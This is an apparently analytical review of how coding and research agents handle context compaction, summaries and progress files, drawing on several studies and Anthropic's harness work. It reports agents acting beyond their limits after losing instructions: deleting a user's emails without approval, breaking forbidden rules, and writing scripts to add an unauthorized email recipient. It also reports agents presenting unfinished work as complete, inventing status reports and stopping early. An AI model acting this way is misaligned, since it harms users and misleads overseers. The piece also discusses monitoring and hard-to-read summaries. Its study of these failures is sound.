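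This fits the larger loss that the untrained 4-billion-parameter model suffered on research questions, but RECAP then almost closed that gap. It did not close the gap on coding, which was 4.0 points before training. With task rewards alone, the coding gap grew to 8.7 points, because training in the long window raised the score by 5.7 points while training with compaction raised it by only 1.0. RECAP's extra objective brought the gap back down to 4.4 points. The trained agent made about 146 tool calls per coding task, compared with 20 per research question, so each summary had to cover far more steps. It may also have had to reopen files after each compaction, which would have used up part of its total allowance.

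Li and colleagues tested two trained versions of Air, each with a long window and with compaction. On SWE-bench, each model did better in the setting it was trained in. The model trained in a long window scored 64.0% there and 62.8% with compaction. The CompactionRL model scored 4.6 points lower in the long window than with compaction, though it still beat the untrained model there by 2.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, both models did better with compaction, and the CompactionRL model scored higher than the other in both settings.

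CompactionRL's gains seem to come more from practice with compaction than from longer training rollouts. Doubling the window in ordinary training made almost no difference when the models later ran with compaction. The model trained at 80,000 tokens scored 62.5% on SWE-bench and 23.6% on Terminal-Bench, and the one trained at 160,000 scored 62.8% and 23.2%. CompactionRL's rollouts could be longer than 160,000 tokens, so this comparison doesn't completely rule out an effect of length.

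Compaction can also help an agent that has a long context window. Wu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter research agent summaries that let it continue past a full window, though it had not been trained with them. They tested windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. On BrowseComp, summaries added 6.8 points with the smallest window and still added 2.3 with the largest. The agent could make 40 tool calls with the smallest window and 120 with the largest, so window size may not explain all of the difference between the two gains.

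### More frequent compaction

Most of these tests involved few compactions. The untrained Flash, for example, compacted about once per SWE-bench run. A model can do well in such a test even if it would lose track of the task after ten compactions.

Jiang and colleagues therefore tested their models with different window sizes while keeping the total at 128,000 tokens. They divided this total into two windows of 64,000, four of 32,000 or eight of 16,000, so the agent could compact up to seven times. Any fall in the score comes mainly from the compactions, not from a smaller total. The comparison slightly disadvantages small windows, because the instructions and the latest summary take up space in every window.

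RECAP's model, which was trained with windows of 32,000 tokens, scored between 60% and 63% on the research questions with all three window sizes. The model trained without compaction did well in a single window of 128,000 tokens but got considerably worse as the windows became smaller, and at 16,000 it was well behind RECAP's model. On the coding tasks, the model trained without compaction was ahead in a single window, but RECAP's model was ahead whenever the agents had to compact, even just once, with two windows of 64,000 tokens.

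At the shorter windows, RECAP's model also beat the version trained with compaction and task rewards alone by a particularly large margin. So practice with compaction is not enough to make a model robust to frequent compaction, and the training objective matters too. These results come from one small model, and Air may be less fragile. After ordinary training in a long window, Air lost only 1.2 points on SWE-bench when it had to compact, although its windows were larger and it probably compacted less often.

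Lu and colleagues tested whether a model can handle more summaries than it had in training. Their search agent trained with at most two summaries and scored 53.0% on 100 test questions under that limit. With a higher limit it scored 60.0%, so it didn't break down as soon as it went beyond its training. But the total amount of text grew along with the number of summaries, so the benefit of further searching could have outweighed some loss of information at each compaction.

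Without special training, repeated compaction tends to hurt performance. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer applications. Success and reliability fell as the context became smaller and compactions more frequent, and fell more steeply on longer tasks, even though the agents could look up earlier information again in the applications. *AgentEHR* (2026) found a similar decline on medical records when the context window shrank from 64,000 tokens to 8,000. Its own method held up better by periodically writing the summary from the full history, which suggests that much of the damage comes from summarizing earlier summaries.

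With Air's window of 80,000 tokens, the billing job would need about 18 compactions, six times CompactionRL's limit. Suppose the warning about time zones has a 95% chance of surviving each one. It would survive three compactions 86% of the time, seven 70% of the time and 18 only 40% of the time. The agent could recover the warning from the code or a failing test, so its success rate might not fall as quickly. But a summarizer that looks reliable over three compactions can lose most such details over 18.

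## What trained summaries keep and what they lose

A summary can be accurate in every line and still leave out a warning about time zones. A summary is faithful if it is true to the history it replaces, useful if it helps the agent succeed at the task, and behavior-preserving if the agent acts as it would have with its full history. Jiang and colleagues reward behavior-preserving summaries in RECAP.

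A summary can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose that by step 68 of the billing job the agent has concluded that a rounding error breaks the invoices, when the real cause is the time zones. A summary that includes this conclusion is faithful and preserves the agent's behavior, since the agent keeps looking for a rounding error, but it isn't useful. A summary that includes only the fact that the invoices fail is accurate but incomplete. It may be more useful, because the agent investigates again instead of continuing to look for a rounding error. A summary that reported that a test had ruled out rounding would also be useful, even though nobody ran such a test.

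A reward for finishing the task favors only usefulness, so it would reinforce a false claim in a summary if the agent went on to succeed. The penalty that Shao and colleagues use to discourage invented content doesn't prevent this, because it depends on when the agent writes a summary, not on whether the summary is true.

### Changing only the summarizer

Li and colleagues measured how much summarizers differ in usefulness. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and changed only the model that wrote its summaries.

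| Summarizer | Success rate | Summaries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash itself | 50.5% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% | 1.13 |

The best summarizer beat the worst by 13 tasks, although the average run contained only about one summary. Flash scored 5.0 points higher with Qwen3.5-27B's summaries than with its own, nearly matching the 5.5 points it gained from all of CompactionRL's training. The gap between the other two summarizers is small enough to be due to chance.

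Qwen3.5-27B read the whole history before it wrote the summary, so it could have worked out the cause of a bug and included the answer. The experiment doesn't separate that kind of help from better retention.

### Longer or shorter summaries

Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, while the tuned prompt that Cassano and Rush used for comparison produced more than 5,000. That prompt asked for nearly a dozen sections, whereas Composer gets little more than a request to summarize the conversation. Because the prompts differ as well as the training, we can't tell how long Composer's summaries would have been without training. Cursor's penalty on tokens does encourage shorter summaries in Composer 2.

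CompactionRL's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training. Its reward has no penalty for length, and its prompt lists nine kinds of information to include, among them errors, pending tasks and all the user's requests. When Li and colleagues left the summary tokens out of the training update, the summaries became shorter. They conclude that training on summaries teaches the model to keep details it will need later. This is plausible, but the model's reasoning at each step also grew with the full method and shrank without the summary tokens, so part of the change may be a general shift in how much the model writes.

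In RECAP, the length of the summaries depended on which training signals Jiang and colleagues added to the task reward. The table gives the average summary length in tokens.

| Added to the task reward | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,146 | 966 |
| Reward for the summary | 1,788 | 917 |
| Self-distillation for later actions | 468 | 557 |
| Both | 709 | 1,003 |

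The reward favors summaries that keep the agent's behavior unchanged, and copying more of the history is an easy way to do that. This could explain why summaries grew on the research questions, but not why they shrank slightly on coding tasks.

Self-distillation shortened summaries by 59% on the research questions and 42% on coding, even though it gives the summary tokens no training signal of their own. Jiang and colleagues suspect that learning from full-history behavior makes the agent more efficient in general, which is consistent with the agent also making fewer tool calls. The same model writes both the actions and the summaries, so a briefer style in the actions could carry over to the summaries.

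In these results, a summary's length did not reliably predict its quality. On the research questions, accuracy was lowest with the longest summaries, but it was not highest with the shortest.

### CompactionRL's test of faithfulness

Li and colleagues also asked a judge model, Claude Opus 5, to compare summaries with the histories they replaced and score the summaries from 0 to 5. The summaries came from CompactionRL's model and from a model that was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and compacted only in testing. The comparison covers 79 tasks on which at least one of the two models compacted, and the researchers repeated each evaluation three times.

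| Criterion | Ordinary training | CompactionRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Current state of code and tests | 3.28 | 3.53 | 0.25 |
| Past failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Correct next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 | 0.29 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 | 0.10 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 | 0.22 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement is probably real but may be tiny. The share of scores between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2% to 11.9%, which may matter more than the average change because one bad summary can ruin a run. Each model summarized its own work, so some of the difference could come from how the runs had gone before compaction.

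Usefulness improved surprisingly little, given that the reward favors it. The record of past failures, where the warning about time zones belongs, improved just as little. On the tasks where both models compacted, CompactionRL's model succeeded 38.1% of the time and the other model 28.6%. Those percentages would fit 8 and 6 successes in 21 tasks, which would be weak evidence.

Some of the weaker summaries recorded that tests had failed but gave the wrong reason. Others presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or described the work as complete because the tests passed, although the code still broke an explicit requirement. In one run, the ordinarily trained model's summary reported an old database failure as current, even though a later test had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. In the comparison, CompactionRL's summary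 described how failed attempts to write a file had corrupted it, and the agent repaired the file and finished the task.

### The Doom summary

Cassano and Rush published one complete summary, from the run in which an early version of Composer got Doom working. The user supplied the game's source code, a file for saving each frame as an image, and vm.js, a program that emulates a MIPS processor. Composer had to build a version of Doom that vm.js could run.

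The summary condenses more than 100,000 tokens of work. It restates the goal and explains that a standard build would fail because vm.js numbers its system calls differently from real MIPS Linux, which is why Composer had written its own small C library. It lists compiler settings, errors already fixed and the location of each important file. It also includes a short warning not to strip the finished program's symbol table, which vm.js needs to find the starting point. Without that warning, Composer could need many steps to rediscover the problem.

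One garbled line appears to describe a compiler option as required, then describes turning it off as the fix for a crash. A careful reader can resolve the contradiction from the settings listed just above, which show that the option was off.

The summary plainly describes an unsolved failure. No image had appeared, and the game had run for 626,581,578 instructions before getting stuck in `abort`, a routine for stopping a program after an error. The summary identifies insufficient memory as a possible cause and lists what to check next, starting with what calls `abort`. If it had described the build as finished, work might have stopped there.

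The summary also records that Composer had changed vm.js, and marks this as important for the next assistant. The original had run out of memory, so Composer rewrote how it stores data. The new version returns zero when the game reads outside its memory, which can hide bugs, according to the summary. The quoted part of the user's request doesn't forbid changing vm.js. But the summary doesn't mention whether the user would accept the change, and its next steps don't include trying the game with the original file. Cassano and Rush report that the final solution was correct, but don't say which version of vm.js it ran on.

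### What a reward for success leaves out

Suppose that at step 40 the user of the billing job tells the agent to leave the table of archived invoices alone, and that the tests never look at that table. Let $q$ be the probability that the next summary keeps this prohibition, and write it as $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that a higher $z$ means a stronger tendency to keep it. With a reward $R$ for success, training changes $z$ in proportion to

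$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[R]}{\partial z} = q(1-q)\big(\mathbb E[R\mid\text{kept}] - \mathbb E[R\mid\text{dropped}]\big).$$

If the agent passes the tests equally often with or without the prohibition in the summary, training does not favor keeping it. If changing the archive makes the job easier, so that the agent passes 60% of the time without the prohibition and 50% with it, training makes the model more likely to drop it. A penalty on summary length also makes this more likely.

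Training gives a model even less reason to keep an instruction to ask first when nobody is there to answer. The coding agents that Jiang and colleagues trained could run commands, edit files or finish, but had no tool for asking a question. Li and colleagues' harness adds an instruction after each compaction to continue "without asking any further questions". Recording doubts about earlier work may also go unrewarded. If the agent suspects that its code rounds refunds incorrectly, but no test covers refunds, recording the doubt can only lead to a check that can't raise the reward.

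Trained models may still keep requirements that the tests don't check. Li and colleagues instruct the model to include every user message, and Jiang and colleagues mention constraints in their prompt, so a model may include these because it follows instructions. Learning to keep the requirements that the tests check could also generalize to the others. CompactionRL's summaries improved most on the task requirements criterion. Composer probably relies more on this generalization because its prompt is so short.

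RECAP's objective more directly rewards keeping a prohibition in the summary. If the agent would have left the archive alone when it had its full history, a summary that leads it to change the archive scores badly even when the tests pass. This works only if the agent has a reason to touch the archive before the next compaction. None of these researchers tested whether summaries keep prohibitions that the task reward ignores.

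### Instructions lost in compaction

The available measurements come from prompted compaction, in which a model summarizes on request without special training. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

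When the user restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. If that was common, it would help explain why restating the instruction wasn't enough.

Researchers inserted 15 different constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and research. The compaction methods they tested, not all of which write summaries, kept 17% of the constraints on average. When they used 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. One of the summarization prompts has a section for constraints and preferences, but summaries written with it still lost most of the constraints. Constraints survived more often when the history was short, when the user marked them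 as important, or when they came late in the conversation.

Most of these tests put the constraint in the user's first message and let the summary replace that message. A harness that keeps the original request word for word, as RECAP's does, would not lose the constraint, but it could still lose the instruction about archived invoices, which the user gave at step 40.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models with requests that an earlier rule forbade, such as emailing a contract outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in the context window, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of episodes. Three judge models checked 81 compacted episodes. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where the rule had survived compaction, and broke it in 40% of the other 63.

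The choice of summarizer mattered here too. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. DeepSeek-V4 broke them in 93% with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM-5.1's. Each figure comes from only 15 episodes, but the differences are large.

Chen's summaries were much shorter than those of the trained models. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate for an agent that writes 1,000 tokens. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) avoids the question of length by comparing compacted contexts that kept the limits on the agent's authority with ones that omitted them. Agents overstepped those limits in 87% of runs when the context omitted them and in 0% when it kept them.

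Wang and Chen each tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI says it trained to support compaction. They used their own compaction setups instead of OpenAI's, so they didn't test the effect of that training. It remains unknown whether trained summaries lose more or fewer instructions than prompted ones.

A harness can avoid much of the problem without training. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, keep a separate list of constraints, and add the list to each summary. The list contained over 90% of the constraints, and the agent then chose the permitted option in at least 93% of tests. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness does not compact.

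### Reported incidents

Wang and colleagues based their inbox test on a real case from February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. In her account, quoted by Willison, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that she lost the entire inbox.

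OpenClaw uses prompted compaction, with the same prompt that Wang and colleagues used in their inbox test. Their result makes Yue's explanation credible, but that explanation can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. She did so several times, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also notes. Those commands were new, so compaction of the earlier conversation could not have removed them.

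*AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an entry dated October 17, 2026, in which OpenAI reported that one of its agents took up an unrelated, malicious task after a context reset. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an email but never ran them. In the quoted entry, OpenAI doesn't say what handoff the agent received or whether its training had included resets.

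### Whether people can read the summaries

Composer, CompactionRL and RECAP all produce summaries in ordinary text, which a person can read and correct. But reading a summary on its own rarely reveals what is missing. For example, a summary that says to delete promotional emails looks complete to anyone who hasn't seen the user's instruction to wait. A reviewer needs at least the user's original messages to catch that omission.

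Because OpenAI encrypts its summaries, customers have to judge a run by the agent's visible actions, but OpenAI keeps some oversight for itself. According to its developer page *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's monitoring covers requests that use its compaction, and can recognize a continued conversation and block it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company also added monitoring of whole runs after a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. This kind of monitoring can catch a forbidden action even when the summary shows no sign of it.

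Researchers are also exploring compaction that stores the history as vectors, lists of numbers that the model uses directly. Cassano and Rush say these methods are currently much slower than compaction to text. Reviewers couldn't read such a memory, so they would have to infer its contents from what the agent does.

Text summaries could become harder to read as well. The model that writes them is usually the one that reads them, and a reward for success doesn't depend on whether people can follow them. Apart from its one garbled line, the Doom summary shows little sign of this. A researcher could test for it by giving a trained model's summaries to a different agent of similar ability. If they helped that agent much less, the trained model might be using a shorthand that other readers don't understand, or it might just be more familiar with the format. Outsiders could run this test on GLM-5.2,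 whose training included CompactionRL.

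## Progress files and early stopping in Claude models

On November 26, 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic published a harness for projects that span multiple context windows. It resets the context between sessions, and each new session learns about the project from ordinary files that earlier sessions left on disk.

### The initializer and the progress file

VentureBeat reports that Anthropic built the harness to prevent two failures. Both could occur when a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 had only a short request to work from, such as to build a clone of Anthropic's chat site. Early in a project, the agent tried to do too much at once and ran out of context partway through, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later, an agent would see how much already worked and declare the whole job finished. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit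 for building agents, already managed context automatically, but that was not enough to prevent either failure.

The harness gives the first session a special prompt, and the agent in that session, called the initializer, prepares the project for the agents that will build it. The initializer writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of the features the finished product should have, then saves them in a first commit, a snapshot in the version-control program Git. The list in Anthropic's example had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In every later session, a coding agent reads the progress file, the Git history and the feature list, builds and tests one feature, commits the code and updates the progress file.

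In the billing job, the list might have an entry for each table and each report. If 140 of 200 entries are still marked "failing", the agent has a reason not to declare the job finished, even if the code looks complete. Working on one entry at a time also limits the damage when a session runs out of context, because the last commit is at most one feature old.

This depends on agents marking the list honestly. Anthropic's October 2025 prompting guide advises developers to remind the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. It recommends a structured format such as JSON for each test's status and free text for progress notes. A sample note records two fixes, names the failing test to look at next and repeats the warning about removing tests. The guide also suggests having each new session run a basic test of the whole application before building anything, which would catch faults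 the previous session left unrecorded.

The same guide suggests that developers consider starting a fresh context window instead of using compaction, because Sonnet 4.5 was "extremely effective at discovering state from the local filesystem". The advice comes from a company that had used both methods, but the guide doesn't include a measured comparison.

Anthropic demonstrated the harness on web applications, and VentureBeat notes that the company left open whether one general coding agent or several specialized ones would work better. Web applications suit this approach because a developer can list most features in advance and test them one by one. A list written on the first day would not include the time zone problem in the billing job. An agent would have to record the problem in the progress notes, and a later agent would have to see that it mattered to a different table.

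### Telling a model how much room is left

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months before the harness, came with a feature called context awareness. At the start of a conversation, Anthropic's servers tell the model the size of its context window. After each tool call, they send an update, for example that it has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, a developer page from October 2025, compares a model without this information to a cooking show contestant who has no clock.

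The page describes Claude as "natively trained to use this context precisely", so that it can keep working until the very end of a task. Anthropic was referring to Claude's use of a count of the space left in a single context window. A month later, OpenAI used the phrase "natively trained" for work across several windows.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, explains this training in more detail. Agents had begun to reach the limit of the context window more often during reinforcement learning, so Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of its window it had used. According to the card, the model learned when and how to wrap up its answer as the limit approached, and to reason more persistently when the limit was further away. Anthropic found that this and other measures, which the card doesn't name, were effective at limiting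 "laziness", in which a model stops early, gives incomplete answers or cuts corners.

The card's description suggests that at least some rollouts ended when the window was full. An agent whose history will be compacted doesn't need to wrap up then. This is only an inference, because the card doesn't describe how rollouts ended, and its account of context awareness doesn't mention compaction, resets or notes.

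### Context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5

In a December 2025 overview of the Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic told developers that context awareness in Sonnet 4.5 "helps prevent premature task abandonment". Yet the same model's context anxiety led Anthropic's engineers to rely on resets. The October 2025 prompting guide also acknowledges that Claude may "naturally try to wrap up work" near the limit. It includes a prompt telling the model that its context will be compacted automatically and that it should not stop early to save tokens.

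Researchers at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that little space remained, even when there was plenty (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise but wrong estimates.

Cognition then enabled a test version of the model's million-token window but still capped its use at 200,000 tokens, and the shortcuts stopped. With 180,000 tokens in the window, the model would normally have 20,000 left, but with the larger window it appeared to have 820,000. The model had the same amount of text to read in both cases, which suggests that the apparent limit caused the shortcuts, rather than the difficulty of working with a long history. Nolan gives no figures for how often the model took shortcuts before or after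 the change.

Context anxiety may be connected to training of the kind Anthropic describes for Haiku 4.5. Suppose that a rollout ends when the window is full and that an unfinished task gets no reward. Near the end of a task, the agent can submit a quick fix that passes 30% of the time, or use another 40,000 tokens on a careful one that passes 70% of the time. With 60,000 tokens left, the careful fix is the better choice. With 30,000 left, the agent can't finish it, so training favors the quick one. An agent that has 60,000 tokens left but estimates that it has 30,000 will therefore submit the quick fix when it had room for the careful one. If the harness compacts the history, the agent should choose the careful fix with either amount left, but this training would never have taught it to do so.

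Cognition's result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Anthropic's detailed account of the training concerns Haiku 4.5, and the developer page has much less detail about Sonnet 4.5's training. Anthropic also reports that the training made Haiku 4.5 less likely to stop early, the opposite of what its engineers found with Sonnet 4.5. Both could be true if the training made a model more persistent far from the limit and quicker to finish near it. The wrong estimates are harder to explain, since Anthropic's servers were supposed to give the model exact counts. A model could also learn to hurry near a limit from any training in which long answers get cut off, without ever being given a count.

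Anthropic attributes the limited success of compaction to the lack of a clean slate, but timing may also matter. If compaction starts at 180,000 tokens and the agent begins to wrap up at 150,000, it may declare the job finished before any compaction happens. In a harness built around resets, when an agent stops after one feature and writes its notes, the agent in the next session opens the list, finds the remaining failures and continues. Resets may therefore have helped partly by making early stopping less harmful, as well as less common.

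### What changed with Opus 4.5

Anthropic's later post about agents that build whole applications, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, describes the harness's use with two more models. The earlier version had used Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the context resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. It also added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and an evaluator, which used the finished application as a person would and reported problems. The coding agent built one feature per sprint, after agreeing with the evaluator on what would count as done.

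| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Yes | No | No |
| Division of the work | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | None |
| Planning | Initializer makes a task list | Planner writes the specification | Planner writes the specification |
| Separate evaluator | No | After each sprint | At the end of the run |

In the post, Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" context anxiety on its own. By itself, this wouldn't be strong evidence of a change in the model, because Anthropic introduced the planner, the evaluator and the sprints at the same time as the model. A model has less opportunity to stop early unnoticed when a sprint is agreed in advance and a separate agent checks the result.

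Anthropic's post about hosted agents gives a cleaner comparison. The company ran Opus 4.5 in the harness it had used for Sonnet 4.5 and reports that the behavior was "gone". It concluded that the resets had become "dead weight". Since the harness stayed the same, the difference must come from the model or from what Anthropic's servers sent it. "Gone" is also slightly stronger than the first post's "largely removed", which allows for occasional cases. Anthropic does not report in either post how many runs it examined or how often either model stopped early.

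Neither post explains why the behavior changed. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.5 specifically not to wrap up early, and the Haiku 4.5 card shows that the company was already working on the problem in October 2025. Opus 4.5 was also more capable in general, so it may have been better at judging how much work remained. Anthropic's servers kept its reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default but removed Sonnet 4.5's, which may have helped Opus 4.5 keep track of why it was doing something.

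It is also possible that Opus 4.5 never received the token counts. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about which models do. The overview from December 2025 lists Opus 4.5 among six models with context awareness. But Anthropic says in the November 2026 version of its page on context windows that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have the feature and that no other model receives the counts. *Prompting best practices*, an Anthropic guide from October 2026, adds Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 to those two but leaves out Opus 4.5.

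If the later pages are right and also hold for 2025, Opus 4.5 may have stopped hurrying partly because it wasn't told how much context it had left. If the December 2025 page is right, Opus 4.5 saw the same kind of count as Sonnet 4.5 but didn't react the same way, which would suggest that the model itself had changed. Anthropic could settle this by running both models with and without the counts, but outside developers can't easily do that because the servers add the counts automatically.

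Early stopping continued after context anxiety ended. When Anthropic described agents falling short on large web applications in November 2025, it named Opus 4.5. An agent that declares a job finished because much of it already works has misjudged the project rather than its context window, so making the window appear larger would not correct the mistake.

In its first test of the new harness, Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with the full harness. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its game didn't respond to the player's input. In the harness, the planner turned the same one-sentence prompt into 16 features over ten sprints, and the evaluator had 27 criteria to check in the third sprint alone. The resulting game was playable. The harness cost more than 20 times as much, and each version ran only once.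 The result suggests that the planner, sprints and evaluator help in combination, but it doesn't show the effect of removing resets, because Anthropic didn't compare the harness with a version that kept them.

### Opus 4.6 and the end of sprints

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while its engineers were trying to simplify the harness. They expected the new model to need less help, because it planned more carefully, sustained long tasks better and was much better at finding information in a long context. They removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run.

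The new test was to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The coding agent worked coherently for more than two hours without the division into sprints that Opus 4.5 had needed. This shows that such a run was possible, but one project can't show how reliable the new arrangement was. The two models also worked on different projects, so the result doesn't compare them directly.

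Opus 4.6 can use a context window of a million tokens, five times as large as Opus 4.5's. As with GPT-5.4, the larger window delays compaction, so the sprints could have become less necessary even if the model had not improved at working from summaries.

The planner stayed because without it the agent started building before it had worked out what the program should include, and produced fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but its value now depended on the task. With Opus 4.5, most projects were near the limit of what the model could do alone, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of that work alone, so the evaluator was unnecessary on easier tasks.

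The evaluator still found serious gaps in the music program. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the second round of checking the record button still captured no sound. The agent had presented these features as complete. So Opus 4.6 could work for hours and still stop before finishing, which was one of the two failures the original feature list was meant to prevent.

An evaluator can also be too generous. In early runs, Claude would identify a real problem, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. Anthropic's engineers revised the evaluator's prompt several times before they found its judgments reasonable. The same leniency could affect a progress file. If the agent that builds a feature also decides when to mark it as passing, the file may list a broken feature as passing, and the agent in the next session would have no reason to recheck it.

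### The Claude 5 models

Anthropic also simplified Claude Code, its main coding product. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every session, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

This is good evidence that newer models need fewer instructions for the kinds of task in those evaluations, but it is weak evidence about progress files or context resets. Many of the deleted instructions concerned other matters, such as how many comments to write in code and how to use particular tools. Some instructions, such as those for checking and reviewing code, were moved to separate files that the model opens when it needs them. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluations or say how many of the tasks filled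 more than one context window.

One of the deleted rules told Claude not to create planning or analysis documents unless the user asked, and to work from the conversation instead of intermediate files. The progress-file harness requires nearly the opposite. Claude Code users also once had to press a key to add something to the project's memory file, but Claude now saves what seems relevant by itself. The model decides more of what to record, but the software still has to store the notes and load them into later sessions.

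Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 performs particularly well when it can record lessons from earlier runs and refer back to them. It recommends keeping one lesson per file with a one-line summary at the top, correcting old notes instead of adding duplicates, and deleting wrong ones. It also advises telling the model to check every claim in a progress report against tool output. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Claims in a progress file need the same check, because a later session may build on a false entry without seeing the work behind it.

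Early stopping has become rare with Fable 5, according to the guide, but it still happens. Deep into a long session, the model may write that it will now run a command and then end its turn without running it, or ask for permission it doesn't need. The harness treats a reply without a tool request as the final answer, so an unattended run ends there. A message such as "continue" is usually enough to restart it, and Anthropic also provides a prompt telling the model to check its last paragraph for promised work it hasn't done. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 still covers finishing long tasks, and its guide to Haiku 5.5 still covers early stopping.

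The guide to Fable 5 describes behavior close to context anxiety as well. In very long sessions, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize its work for a successor, or stops working early. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide these counts where possible, or to tell the model it has ample context left.

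In October 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had presented a running count as a way to keep Claude working to the end of a task. The new advice makes a connection with Sonnet 4.5's behavior more plausible, since a visible count appears to make a second model wrap up early. However, Fable 5 doesn't receive counts from Anthropic's servers, and the guide doesn't say whether its training included any. The model may simply treat a falling number as a sign to finish. Developers could test how much the count matters by running Fable 5 on the same long tasks with no countdown, an accurate one and one that overstates the remaining space.

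Cognition's view of Claude has changed since it reported on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story from July 2026, describes how Cognition trusts Fable 5 to work through the night. That fits Anthropic's description of a model that can complete runs lasting several days, but a customer story is weak evidence about why Cognition's view changed. Possible reasons include Fable 5's greater capability, its million-token context window, and the long time Cognition has had to adapt Devin to Claude.

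### What Anthropic says about training

Anthropic's documentation supports a fairly narrow claim about training. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to use information about its remaining context, and its developer page from October 2025 made a similar statement about Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The words "natively trained" were gone from that page by November 2026, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic stopped this kind of training. The page now limits context awareness to two models from 2025, one of which Anthropic has deprecated. It directs developers who want to set a budget for another model to a separate feature, task budgets.

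The November 2026 page covers models up to Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It recommends compaction on Anthropic's servers, which is available for Claude 4.6 and later models, as the main way to manage long conversations. It doesn't mention training any of these models on compacted histories or for task budgets. Anthropic could have done either and left it out of a page written for customers.

Anthropic's guides describe how well its models use progress files and memory, but don't explain what produces this performance. The October 2025 guide praises Sonnet 4.5's ability to track its work across sessions, and the October 2026 version extends this to Anthropic's latest models. The Fable 5 guide reports that the model benefits from notes, but doesn't say that Anthropic trained it to write or use them. For images, the same guide does mention training, saying that Fable 5 "is trained to use bash and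 crop tools". This difference may only reflect what Anthropic thought developers needed to know.

A model could also learn to work from a progress file without training designed for it. An agent that opens an unfamiliar project has to read its documentation, look through the Git history, run the tests and decide what to do next. A fresh session in Anthropic's harness does much the same, so ordinary programming practice could account for much of Claude's skill at resuming work. Such practice is less likely to teach a model which discoveries to record for a later session, because no later session reads the notes when a task fits in one context window.

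## Whether longer runs should be credited to the harness or to training

Anthropic dropped context resets when Opus 4.5 no longer needed them. The model may have learned to manage without them, or the need may have disappeared for another reason, such as the model no longer seeing a count of its remaining tokens. Only the first explanation would be absorption, in which a model learns to do by itself what its harness used to do or prompt it to do.

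### Absorption, function by function

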